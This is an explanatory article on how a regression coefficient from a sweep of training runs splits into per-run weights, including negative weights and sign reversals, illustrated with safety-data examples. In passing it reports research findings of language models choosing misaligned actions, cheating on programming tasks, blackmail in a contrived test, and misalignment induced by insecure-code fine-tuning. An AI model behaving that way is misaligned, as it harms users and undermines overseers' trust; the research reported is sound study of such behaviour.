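# Which training runs drive an attributed effect: regression weights in ablation sweeps

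## What does it mean to attribute a model's behaviour to a training change?

To attribute a model's behaviour to a training change is to claim that the change caused the behaviour. Language model developers often make such claims, for example that a data filter made a model safer or that a new reward made it more prone to cheat. When the evidence comes from many training runs, they often fit a linear regression, which reduces the measurements to one number, or coefficient, for the change. That coefficient is a weighted sum of the measurements. The weights show which runs the estimate depends on, and some of them can have an unexpected sign.

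Suppose a team wants to know whether adding safety data lowers a language model's rate of harmful answers. The team trains the model further on mathematics problems, a step known as *fine-tuning*, and mixes safety data (harmful requests paired with refusals) into some of the training sets but not others. Each execution of the training procedure, from the starting weights to the last saved model, is a *run*. A *checkpoint* is a model saved at one point of a run or after one stage of training. The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data, and the *configuration* is the rest of its settings, such as model size, learning rate and data mix. The safety data is the *intervention*, the training change whose effect the team wants to know, and a run that receives it is *treated*. A set of runs that differ in settings the team chose is a *sweep*, and it is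 an *ablation sweep* if the runs add or remove interventions. The team sends harmful requests to the last checkpoint of each run and records the share that get a harmful answer, which is the *outcome*.

Even a sweep this simple can give inconsistent results. *DataRx* (2026), a study of how to choose safety data for fine-tuning, reports highly inconsistent gains from mixing in safety examples at random. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran fine-tuning five times for each pairing of model and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model of about a billion parameters could end with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82. A team with one treated and one untreated run could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of its safety data.

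### The effect in one run

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of interventions, has a precise way to state what the team is after. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, argue that many development decisions fit its framework, from the choice of data mixture to the choice of evaluation. For run $i$, write $y_i(1)$ for the outcome with the intervention and $y_i(0)$ for the outcome without it. The effect in that run is the difference:

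$$\tau_i = y_i(1) - y_i(0)$$

If a run ends at 12% harmful answers with the safety data and would have ended at 20% without it, the data's effect is −8 percentage points. The team can measure only one of these outcomes, because a run either includes the data or doesn't. The unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual.

Training is kinder than medicine in this respect, since the team can start again with the same configuration and seed and leave the safety data out. That comes close to the missing outcome, though usually not all the way. Taking examples out of the training set changes the order in which the others arrive, even under the same seed, and Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, lists nondeterministic implementation details as a further source of variation. So researchers mostly aim at averages. Huang compares two models by their expected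 accuracy over repeated runs. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the effect of a treatment $a$ for one training recipe $\psi$, meaning everything controllable about the training:

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\emptyset) \mid \psi]$$

Here $\emptyset$ stands for the unmodified recipe. The $\psi$ means that an effect is specific to a recipe, so the same effect may not appear in a larger model or a longer run.

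Even the sign of an effect can change with model size and training length. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it, then measured how well the models predicted other text. At 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave better results than the raw sample however long training went on. At 330 million parameters and above, the raw sample gave better results than all five, given enough training steps. A plausible reason is that filtering leaves less text (the strictest filter kept 2.1% of the tokens), so a long run has to repeat it, while a large model can still learn something from documents that only make a small one worse.

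A filter with a different purpose can become more effective as models get larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters with medical text removed from the pretraining data, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model. The gap was smaller for smaller models.

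Timing also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same package of safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling of answers, the models that got it after 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining. With a decoding method that discards continuations likely to be unsafe, starting at 0% was best. Starting later also means less safety data in total, so the comparison varies both timing and amount.

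Learning rates can do the same to a comparison of datasets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a small GPT-2 model on a web dataset and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original did better at one common learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. Their explanation starts from a single training step of size $\eta$, which changes the validation loss (the prediction error on held-out text) by roughly

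$$\Delta \ell_{\text{val}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \ell_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla \ell + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell^{\top} H\, \nabla \ell$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the training loss and $H$ describes the curvature of the validation loss. At a small $\eta$ the first term dominates, and the better dataset is the one whose gradient points the same way as the validation gradient. The second term grows with the square of $\eta$, so at a larger learning rate it can reverse the order.

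### One coefficient for many runs

A regression has to sum up all this variety in one number. For the safety-data sweep it reads

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta D_i + \gamma_1 X_{i1} + \dots + \gamma_k X_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

The outcome of a run is a baseline, plus $\beta$ if the run is treated, plus a contribution from each control, plus an error. The variable $D_i$ is 1 for a treated run and 0 for an untreated one. A *control* is another variable in the regression, such as model size or learning rate, that is held fixed when calculating $\beta$. The error $\varepsilon_i$ covers all other influences on the outcome, including random variation from the seed. Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. With no controls, $\beta$ is the average outcome of the treated runs minus the average outcome of the untreated ones.

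People usually read $\beta$ as the effect of adding safety data on the harmful-answer rate, other things being equal. That reading is fine if the effect is the same in every run and the choice of which runs to treat was unrelated to anything else that changed the outcomes. If effects differ, the outcome of run $i$ is $y_i(0) + \tau_i D_i$, with its own effect $\tau_i$, and least squares estimates a weighted combination of these effects, with weights that depend on the design of the sweep. König and colleagues describe the same problem in studies that pool several model families, where pooling makes the estimate more precise but the average may not describe any one family well. Calculating the weight on each run lets a reader check which runs drive the estimate.

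The choice of controls is also a causal question. Huang warns against controlling for early validation loss or gradient norms in a pooled regression, because these arise during the run. If safety data lowers the harmful-answer rate partly by changing early training, controlling for those changes will absorb part of the effect. Model size and learning rate don't have this problem because the team sets them before the run.

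More data will not necessarily help. Frauen and colleagues distinguish identifiability (whether the data could determine the effect at all under stated assumptions) from estimation (how well a finite amount of data determines it). If an AI judge that favours long answers does all the scoring, more judged answers give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Something similar can happen with training runs. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) presents regression models that predict benchmark scores from the design decisions behind language models openly released from 2019 to 2024. No one assigned those decisions at random, and adding more models would not change that.

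### Two attributions from 2026

Published attributions often rest on far fewer runs than a regression would need. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes most of the Gemini models' safety-relevant properties to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The team applied SFT with the Gemini data mixture to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The scores were very similar across tests of misalignment, unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating on programming tasks.

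In the regression, $D$ marks the later stages, there are four models, and $\beta$ is close to zero. This is good evidence that the later stages added little in these two models, on these tests. It is weaker evidence about SFT itself, which every model in the comparison had received. One reader of Google DeepMind's post asked how much of the effect comes from pretraining and how much from SFT, which would require a comparison with the pretraining-only models. We also can't infer from the result what reinforcement learning would do to a model that had skipped SFT. The team limits the finding to Gemini and expects that it may change in future versions. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that questions about the role of training data often require the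 data and intermediate checkpoints as well as the weights, and that several seeds allow stronger conclusions.

The second example varies the pretraining data directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four 6.9-billion-parameter models on questions that offer an aligned and a misaligned course of action. The baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and a model whose training data lacked most discussion of AI did so 31% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems, about 1% of the data, raised the baseline's rate to 51%, while adding a similar amount about well-behaved ones cut it to 9%. The error bars cover eight prompt wordings but, understandably, not repeated training runs, which take roughly 20,000 GPU-hours each. Variation between random seeds seems unlikely to explain a drop of 36 points. The evidence for the 6-point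 rise is much weaker, and the rise disappeared on a second set of questions that had no matching synthetic documents.

### Four kinds of sweep

How much we can learn from a coefficient depends on which combinations of settings the team ran. A *full factorial* sweep covers every combination. Huang's experiment crossed three image-classification architectures with three datasets and trained 50 runs of each pairing, 450 in all. Full factorial sweeps are practical for small image classifiers but soon become impractical for language models, because each additional on/off intervention doubles the number of combinations.

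A common way to use fewer configurations is to change one thing at a time from a baseline, so that three interventions need four configurations instead of eight. Tice and colleagues use this design in their main comparison. *HyperSafe* (2026), a paper on restoring safety to fine-tuned models, uses it in a table where each row drops one category of training data. Removing the instruction-following data raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.05% to 4.88%, while no other removal takes it above 0.15%. But that removal also cuts the most data, leaving 12 of 18 domains where the others leave 15 or 16, so some of the increase could come from the amount removed rather than the kind.

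This kind of sweep measures each effect only at the baseline. Tice and colleagues also trained a model with both the AI-related filter and the documents about well-behaved systems, which completes a two-by-two factorial. It did about as well as the model with the documents alone. The filter therefore makes a 14-point difference by itself but apparently almost none once the documents are included, and a single coefficient for the filter would fall somewhere between the two.

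In a *random search*, a computer draws the settings of each run from ranges the team has fixed. If the draw also decides which runs get the intervention, independently of everything else, treated and untreated runs otherwise differ only by chance. The team loses that guarantee if it draws learning rates at random but picks the treated runs by hand.

The last kind is a *guided search*, in which earlier results decide what to run next. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* uses this approach to follow up the Gemini finding. The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project and, for chosen subsets of prompts, replaced the answers in the Olmo data with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It chose most of the subsets by guessing what might matter, and one because of an earlier experiment. This is a sensible way to look for a cause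 with limited resources, but the runs are not assigned at random, which complicates any regression on the results.

### Runs and training examples

The Gemini follow-up also briefly discusses *training data attribution*, which shares much of its vocabulary with regression weights but starts from a trained model and looks for the training examples responsible for its behaviour. A common tool is the influence function, which approximates how a prediction would change if one example counted slightly less in training. König and colleagues note that the approximation is accurate for simple models such as linear regression but breaks down for frontier models. Regression weights describe a whole sweep, with the run as the unit. They are exact, because the coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, but they cannot identify individual documents in a training set.

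Replacing the answers in training examples can change a model's behaviour even when deleting the examples has little effect. Google DeepMind found small sets of prompts, between 5% and 10% of the total, that controlled two odd behaviours: blackmail in a contrived test, and disbelief that the year is 2026. Replacing Gemini's answers on those prompts with Olmo's removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. A method that scores examples by the effect of removing them would therefore tend to rate these as unimportant, even though runs that differ only in which model wrote the answers show a large effect.

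The weights come from econometrics and statistics, where the rows of the data are usually people. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta derive them in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) and use them to check, among other things, how much a single observation matters. *Notes on Causation, Comparison, and Regression* (2023) illustrates them by drawing each person at a size proportional to their weight, with negatively weighted people upside down. No published study appears to have computed such weights for a sweep of training runs, so using them there is a proposal. Huang applies regression adjustment to runs, but to narrow confidence intervals. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), by Lesci and colleagues, uses difference-in-differences, another econometric method, which compares trends over time in treated and untreated groups. The paper tracks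 performance across checkpoints to estimate how much a model memorises, but the treated units are pieces of training text, not runs.

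## How does a regression coefficient divide into one weight per run?

In a made-up sweep of 14 runs, eight train a small model, four a large model and two a very large one. The team adds safety data to four of the small runs, one of the large runs and both of the very large runs. Small models end with a harmful-answer rate of 20% without the safety data and 16% with it. Large models end at 30% without it and 10% with it, and both very large models end at 6%. Seeds make no difference in this example, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

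The treated runs average 12 points below the untreated ones. Some of that gap may come from model size, because both of the very large runs are treated. When the team adds size to the regression as a control, the coefficient on the safety data changes from −12 to −8.4. This is between the effect in small models (−4) and the effect in large ones (−20), but the usual regression output doesn't show why it is −8.4 rather than some other value in that range.

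### From residuals to weights

The weights come from a preliminary regression that predicts the treatment $D_i$ from the controls, without using the outcome. If the controls are yes/no variables for each size, the prediction $\hat D_i$ is the share of runs of that size that are treated: 0.5 for small, 0.25 for large and 1 for very large.

The next step is to subtract the prediction from the actual treatment. The difference is the *residualised treatment*, the part of the treatment variable that the controls can't predict:

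$$d_i = D_i - \hat D_i$$

Dividing each residual by the sum of all the squared residuals gives the *outcome weight* of the run, and the coefficient is the weighted sum of the outcomes:

$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j^2}, \qquad \beta = \sum_i w_i y_i$$

In this sweep the squared residuals add up to 2.75, of which the small runs contribute 2 and the large runs 0.75.

| Size | Safety data | Runs | Outcome | $\hat D_i$ | $d_i$ | Weight per run |
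|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | yes | 4 | 16% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 |
| Small | no | 4 | 20% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2/11 ≈ −0.18 |
| Large | yes | 1 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3/11 ≈ 0.27 |
| Large | no | 3 | 30% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1/11 ≈ −0.09 |
| Very large | yes | 2 | 6% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the outcomes by the weights and adding up gives the coefficient:

$$\beta = \frac{4(2)(16) - 4(2)(20) + 3(10) - 3(1)(30)}{11} = -\frac{92}{11} \approx -8.4$$

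This calculation follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which Hazlett and Shinkre (2024) use in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* to derive the weights for ordinary least squares (OLS). They point out that an observation gets more weight when its treatment status is more surprising given its controls. In this sweep, the one large run with safety data is the most surprising, so it has the largest weight.

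### Why the weighted sum equals the coefficient

The weights have three properties, which are enough to prove the result:

$$\sum_i w_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i X_{ik} = 0 \ \text{ for every control } k, \qquad \sum_i w_i D_i = 1$$

The first two hold because least-squares residuals sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every variable used in the prediction. The third follows from writing $D_i$ as $\hat D_i + d_i$. The prediction $\hat D_i$ is a combination of the controls, so it contributes nothing to the sum $\sum d_i D_i$. The sum therefore equals $\sum d_i^2$, and dividing by $\sum d_i^2$ gives 1.

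Now take the fitted regression, in which $e_i$ is the leftover error of run $i$. Multiply both sides by $w_i$ and add up over the runs:

$$\sum_i w_i y_i = \hat\alpha \underbrace{\sum_i w_i}_{0} + \beta \underbrace{\sum_i w_i D_i}_{1} + \sum_k \hat\gamma_k \underbrace{\sum_i w_i X_{ik}}_{0} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i e_i}_{0} = \beta$$

The last term is zero because least squares makes the errors uncorrelated with the treatment and the controls, and $w_i$ is a combination of those. The proof holds whether or not the regression describes training well, so the weights are correct even if the regression is badly chosen.

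These properties determine how the coefficient responds to changes in the runs' results. If a stricter AI judge added 5 points to the harmful-answer rate of every run, or of only the large models, the coefficient would stay the same because the weights cancel within each size. But if the rate fell by another 5 points in every treated run, the coefficient would fall by exactly 5 points.

Since $D_i$ is either 0 or 1, the treated weights sum to 1 and the untreated weights to −1, so the coefficient is the difference between two weighted averages. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta describe it this way in *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference*, and prove that the treated and untreated groups always have the same weighted mean for every control. Here, both groups have 8/11 of their weight on small runs and 3/11 on large ones, while the full sweep is 57% small, 29% large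 and 14% very large. The regression therefore makes the two groups comparable to each other, but not to the sweep as a whole.

### Weights before any training

The weights depend only on the treatments and controls, so a team can calculate them from a list of planned runs. In this case, the team would find that the two very large runs, probably the most expensive in the sweep, will contribute nothing to the estimate. Leaving the safety data out of one of these two runs would raise their combined share of the effect from zero to 15% without adding any runs.

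The weights also determine how much seed noise gets into the estimate. If that noise is independent across runs and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, the standard error of the coefficient is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

or about $0.60\sigma$ here. Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta prove that the regression weights are the least variable ones that sum to one in each group and give both groups the same control means as the regression does.

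Chattopadhyay and Zubizarreta also suggest a more intuitive measure, the *effective sample size*. For each group, it is the square of the summed absolute weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The seven treated runs in the sweep are equivalent to about 4.8 equally weighted runs, and the seven untreated runs to about 6.4. In their example, a study of a job-training program with 2,490 untreated people, the effective size of the untreated group was 48% of its actual size.

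An average can hide how much depends on one run. A 9-point swing from the seed alone, like the one in the fine-tuning study described earlier, would move the coefficient by 2.5 points if it happened in the treated large run. In an untreated large run, it would move the coefficient by 0.8 points. (Deleting a run is a different matter, because the regression then has to be fitted again.)

### Which effects the coefficient averages

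Substituting $y_i = y_i(0) + \tau_i D_i$ into the weighted sum gives

$$\beta = \sum_i w_i\, y_i(0) + \sum_i w_i D_i\, \tau_i$$

The first sum is zero if all runs of one size would have had the same outcome without the safety data. If they would not, it is still zero on average, provided the team chose the treated runs at random within each size. The second sum contains the *effect weights*, the numbers that multiply the effects. The four treated small runs have 2/11 each, or 72.7% in total. The treated large run has 27.3% and the very large runs have nothing, so the coefficient is

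$$0.727 \times (-4) + 0.273 \times (-20) \approx -8.4$$

The very large models could have ended at 60% instead of 6% without changing it.

The same reasoning works for any sweep with a yes/no control for each group. In a group with $n$ runs and a treated share $p$, each treated run has a residual of $1 - p$, and there are $np$ of them. The group's share of the effect weight is therefore proportional to

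$$n\,p\,(1-p)$$

The economist Joshua Angrist published this formula in 1998. People call it *variance weighting* because $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes/no variable. This variance is highest when half the runs in a group are treated and zero when all or none are. If the team had treated two of the large runs instead of one, the large models' share would have been one third, and the coefficient would have been −9.3, the plain average over the 12 small and large runs.

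With equal seed noise, the gap between treated and untreated runs has a variance of $\sigma^2(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.5\sigma^2$ for the small runs and $\sigma^2(1 + 1/3) \approx 1.33\sigma^2$ for the large runs. Weighting each gap by the inverse of its variance gives a ratio of 2 to 0.75, the same as in the regression. If the effect were the same at every size, this weighting would be the most precise way to combine the two gaps.

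When the effects differ, gaining the extra precision changes which effect the team estimates, and the gain can be tiny. In this sweep, weighting the small and large runs by how many there are of each would raise the standard error by only about 1%, but would move the estimate from −8.4 to −9.3.

Aronow and Samii, in *Effect estimates are almost always “local.” So what?*, distinguish the nominal sample, which researchers collected, from the *effective sample*, which the regression uses to estimate the effect. The effective sample is the nominal sample with each observation weighted by a quantity whose expected value is the variance of the treatment given the controls. For a run, that quantity is $d_i^2$. Only two of the three model sizes in the sweep are in its effective sample. Aronow and Samii argue that a regression on a representative sample therefore only appears to be general. Similarly,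 including very large runs in a sweep can mislead a reader into assuming that the estimate is evidence about models of that size.

Hazlett and Shinkre attribute the weights to a regression that wrongly assumes the effect is the same in every group. They prefer to avoid the problem by using estimators that let the effect vary across groups, rather than diagnose it afterwards. That makes sense when the data are available and every group has treated and untreated members. A reader with only a published coefficient and a list of runs can still calculate the weights.

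### Size as a number

Teams often enter model size as a single number, such as the logarithm of the parameter count, instead of a yes/no variable for each size. The same three steps still give the outcome weights, but Angrist's formula no longer gives the exact effect weights. The formula requires the treated share to be a linear function of the controls, and here the share falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then rises to 1 as the models get larger.

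If the team codes the three sizes as 0, 1 and 2, the predicted treatments become 0.42, 0.56 and 0.69, and the coefficient changes from −8.4 to −11.6. The very large runs now have 18% of the effect weight, even though there are no untreated runs of that size to compare them with. The regression instead extrapolates a straight line from the smaller sizes.

The weights also no longer cancel within each size. They sum to +0.18 for the small runs, −0.37 for the large ones and +0.18 for the very large ones. If the untreated harmful-answer rate changes linearly with the size code, multiplying each sum by the rate at that size and adding the results still gives zero. If the rate peaks at the large models, the total is negative and appears in the coefficient as a benefit of safety data. Hazlett and Shinkre derive a general formula that includes this discrepancy.

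A numerical control can also push the predicted treatment above 1, which gives a treated run a negative weight, although that doesn't happen here.

### Smaller groups get larger weights

Variance weighting has a consequence that Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, describes as surprising. The coefficient is a weighted average of two effects: the average effect in the treated units (ATT) and the average effect in the untreated units, had they received the treatment (ATU). The smaller the treated group, the larger the weight on its effect:

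$$\beta = \omega_1\,\text{ATT} + (1 - \omega_1)\,\text{ATU}, \qquad \omega_1 = \frac{(1-\rho)\,V_0}{\rho V_1 + (1-\rho) V_0}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of units treated, and $V_1$ and $V_0$ are the variances of the predicted treatment among the treated and untreated units. The algebra holds for almost any regression. To read the two averages as causal effects, we must also assume that the controls account for how the treated units differ from the others, and that average outcomes with and without treatment are linear in the predicted treatment. Słoczyński's *Online Appendix for “Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous”* (2020) proves that, under these assumptions, Angrist's formula follows from this one.

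Without the very large runs, which have no weight, there are 5 treated and 7 untreated runs. The average effect is −7.2 in the treated runs, most of which are small, and would be −10.9 in the untreated ones. Putting the variances (0.0100 and 0.0153) into the formula gives $\omega_1 = 0.68$, so the treated runs' average effect has 68% of the weight, although they are 42% of the runs. Averaging the two effects with these weights gives −8.4 again.

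To estimate the effect in treated runs, we use the untreated runs to predict how the treated runs would have ended without the safety data. If there are many untreated runs, the prediction is good, and least squares gives more weight to the effect it can estimate well. This is fine for precision, but it gives the larger group too little influence on an average that is supposed to represent all runs.

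If $V_1$ and $V_0$ are equal, the weight on the ATT is the untreated share, $1 - \rho$. Słoczyński offers this as a rule of thumb, which would give 58% here. By the same rule, the regression coefficient is close to the average effect over all units when about half of them are treated. In a sweep with many treated variants and only one or two untreated baselines, the coefficient would mostly describe the effect in configurations like the baselines.

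Słoczyński re-analyses a job-training program whose participants were only 1.1% of the people in the data, yet their effect gets 98.3% of the weight. The regression puts the program's effect on annual earnings at $794, combining an estimated gain of $928 for participants with an estimated loss of $6,840 for everyone else. That coefficient is a reasonable answer to whether the program helped the disadvantaged people who took part, but it has the wrong sign as an estimate of what the program would do for the whole sample.

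Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, finds the same pattern in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. Remote jobs are 13% of the postings, but 81% of the weight is on the effect of remote work in those jobs. Farahat is mainly concerned with what happens when a language model classifies postings as remote or not. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid better than the ones it caught, so the estimated pay premium for remote work was about 9% instead of about 15%.

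A team that records its own interventions is unlikely to mislabel whether a run was treated. The risk is higher for researchers who infer from public documentation which models received some kind of training. In the 14-run sweep, recording the treated large run as untreated would leave no variation in treatment among the large models, so their weights would drop to zero and the coefficient would change from −8.4 to −4.

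### How much of the sweep the estimate can represent

Poirier and Słoczyński (2024), in *Quantifying the Internal Validity of Weighted Estimands*, turn the unevenness of the weights into a single number. They look for the largest part of a population whose average effect is certain to equal the coefficient, however the effects vary between groups. For a regression with variance weights, its share of the population is

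$$\frac{\text{mean of } p(1-p)}{\text{maximum of } p(1-p)}$$

In the 14-run sweep, the mean of $p(1-p)$ is 2.75/14, or about 0.196, and the maximum is 0.25, so the measure is 11/14, or 79%. The 11 counts all eight small runs, which have the highest value of $p(1-p)$, three of the four large runs, which have three quarters of that value, and neither of the very large runs, which have a value of zero. The average effect in these 11 runs is $(8 \times -4 + 3 \times -20)/11 \approx -8.4$, which matches the coefficient.

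The measure would be 100% if half the runs of every size were treated. It would also be 100% if the treated share were, say, 20% in some sizes and 80% in the others, because $p(1-p)$ is the same for both. It falls to zero if any group has a negative weight, because then no part of the population is certain to have an average effect equal to the coefficient.

The measure also bounds the average effect over the whole sweep. Suppose the team is confident that the safety data never raises the harmful-answer rate and never lowers it by more than 30 points. The coefficient covers 11/14 of the sweep, and the remaining 3/14 could have any effect between −30 and 0. A reader who has only the coefficient and the measure can therefore conclude that the overall average is between −13.0 and −6.6 points. If the team knows the effects at each size, only the very large runs are uncertain, and it can narrow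 the range to between −12.3 and −8.0.

Poirier and Słoczyński recommend that researchers report this number alongside their estimates. It is easy to calculate and needs no outcome data, but it can be misleading on its own because it doesn't show which runs are missing. Here the value is 79%, and the missing 21% includes every very large run. Those runs matter most if the sweep is meant to decide how to train a very large model. A table of weights by model size would make the problem obvious.

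### Doses instead of on and off

Many interventions come in amounts, such as the number of safety examples or the share of harmful data left in the training set. The derivation still works when $D_i$ is a dose. With no controls, the weight of a run is

$$w_i = \frac{D_i - \bar D}{\sum_j (D_j - \bar D)^2}$$

where $\bar D$ is the mean dose. The weight grows in proportion to the distance from the mean. A run at exactly the mean dose counts for nothing, while a few runs at an extreme dose can dominate the slope. With controls, the distance is from the dose that the controls predict.

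Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Conditional misalignment*. They study models that behave badly in many unrelated situations after fine-tuning on insecure code. In one experiment, they tried to repair such models by training them further on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, with three seeds for each amount. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. But 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code training.

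Dubiński and colleagues report a separate rate for each amount, which is the clearest way to present three doses. If someone fitted a single slope to the nine GPT-4o runs instead, the weights would depend heavily on how they measured the dose:

| Chat examples | Runs | Weight per run, dose in thousands | Weight per run, dose as base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | −0.020 | −0.167 |
| 1,000 | 3 | −0.015 | 0 |
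| 10,000 | 3 | +0.035 | +0.167 |

The two columns use different units, so only their patterns can be compared. If the dose is the raw number of examples, the mean is 3,700, so the runs with 100 and 1,000 examples both get negative weights. The slope essentially compares the 10,000-example runs with all the others. On a logarithmic scale the doses are evenly spaced, and the 1,000-example runs fall at the mean and get zero weight.

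The fitted slope is a weighted average of the slope from 100 to 1,000 examples and the slope from 1,000 to 10,000. The weight on each stretch is the sum of the outcome weights of all runs at or above its upper end, multiplied by its length. On the raw scale, the upper stretch has 95% of the weight and the lower one 5%. On the logarithmic scale, they have 50% each. If most of the repair happens in the first thousand examples, the raw slope will reflect little of it.

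In another experiment in the paper, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with benign chat in a single training set, varying the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%. They trained three seeds at most shares but six at 20%, 50% and 90%. The mean share across the 18 GPT-4o runs at those three levels is 53%, so in a slope fitted to them, each run at 50% would have only about a tenth of the weight of a run at 20% or 90%.

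That would be a poor use of the additional seeds at 50%. Dubiński and colleagues used them to check whether unusual patterns on individual questions were just noise. On some questions, misaligned answers peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code. A slope that gives almost no weight to the middle of the range can't detect such a peak. Averaged over all questions, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt was already 22.3% when a fifth of the data was insecure code, and reached only 25.0% at nine tenths. A slope between those two shares would be close to flat, even though insecure code clearly had a large effect.

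## Why can a treated run count against the effect, and when is that harmless?

A treated run counts against the effect when the controls predict a treatment value above 1 for it. Its residual is then negative, which makes its effect weight negative too, so a larger benefit in that run makes the estimated benefit smaller. Four runs are enough for this to happen and to give the whole estimate the wrong sign.

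Suppose a team trains a small and a large model, each once for a short time and once for a long time. Safety data is part of the team's usual recipe, so the team leaves it out of only the small, short run, which takes the least compute. The regression has additive controls, meaning one yes/no variable for size and one for length, whose contributions are added together. Without safety data, 40% of answers would be harmful in every run. The data lowers that share by 10 points in two of the treated runs and by 30 points in the third, the large, long one.

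| Model | Training | Safety data | Outcome | $\hat D_i$ | $d_i$ | Outcome weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | short | no | 40% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Large | short | yes | 30% | 0.75 | 0.25 | +1 |
| Small | long | yes | 30% | 0.75 | 0.25 | +1 |
| Large | long | yes | 10% | 1.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

The squared residuals add up to 0.25, so the weights are 1 and −1, and the coefficient is

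$$\beta = y_{\text{large, short}} + y_{\text{small, long}} - y_{\text{small, short}} - y_{\text{large, long}} = 30 + 30 - 40 - 10 = +10$$

Taken at face value, this means safety data raises the harmful-answer rate by 10 points, although it lowered the rate in all three runs that received it, by an average of 16.7 points. Econometricians call this a *sign reversal*.

The usual checks would not catch this error. The regression fits all four outcomes exactly, with coefficients of −20 for a large model, −20 for long training and +10 for safety data, but it has four coefficients for four runs and so would fit any outcomes exactly. More seeds would not help either. With 25 seeds for each of the four configurations and seed noise of 5 points, the expected coefficient for safety data would still be +10, with a standard error of only 2 points, so the wrong answer would look highly significant.

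### Treated runs as a comparison group

Rearranging the formula shows where the +10 comes from:

$$\beta = (y_{\text{large, short}} - y_{\text{small, short}}) - (y_{\text{large, long}} - y_{\text{small, long}})$$

The first bracket compares a large model that has the safety data with a small one that doesn't, and comes to −10. Part of that gap could be due to size, so the regression subtracts the gap between the two long runs, which both have the data and differ by −20. In this example, size has no effect by itself, and the 20-point gap arises entirely because the data works better in the large model. The regression has no term for that, so it attributes the 20 points to size. It therefore predicts that size alone will make the large, short run end 20 points below the small run without the data. The large run ends only 10 points lower, and the missing 10 points count against the safety data.

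*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) calls this kind of comparison forbidden because it uses already-treated units as the control group. The name is a little harsh, because the comparison is useful when the effect is the same in every treated run. If the data had lowered the rate by 10 points in all of them, the second bracket would be zero, the coefficient would correctly be −10, and the comparison would make the estimate more precise.

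The problem is best known from studies of policies that different places adopt at different times. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) studies regressions with one control per group and one per period. Of the empirical articles published in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2012, 20% used such regressions. In the paper's smallest example, which has two groups and three periods, the effects on the three treated observations are 1, 1 and 4, but the coefficient is −0.5. The paper proves that negative weights are more likely for groups that are treated most of the time, and in periods when most groups are treated.

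The same logic gives a simple rule for sweeps with equally many runs of every size and length. The predicted treatment is the treated share among runs of that size, plus the treated share among runs of that length, minus the treated share overall. A treated run therefore has a negative weight if

$$p_{\text{size}} + p_{\text{length}} > 1 + p_{\text{overall}}$$

For the large, long run, this compares 1 + 1 with 1.75. A bigger grid with as few baselines has the same problem. With three sizes, three lengths and only the smallest, shortest run untreated, four of the eight treated runs have an effect weight of −1/4 and the other four have +1/2.

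Negative weighting can also occur in logistic regression, a common choice when each answer is either harmful or not. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) shows this using overdose deaths as its example.

### Separate controls and extra baselines

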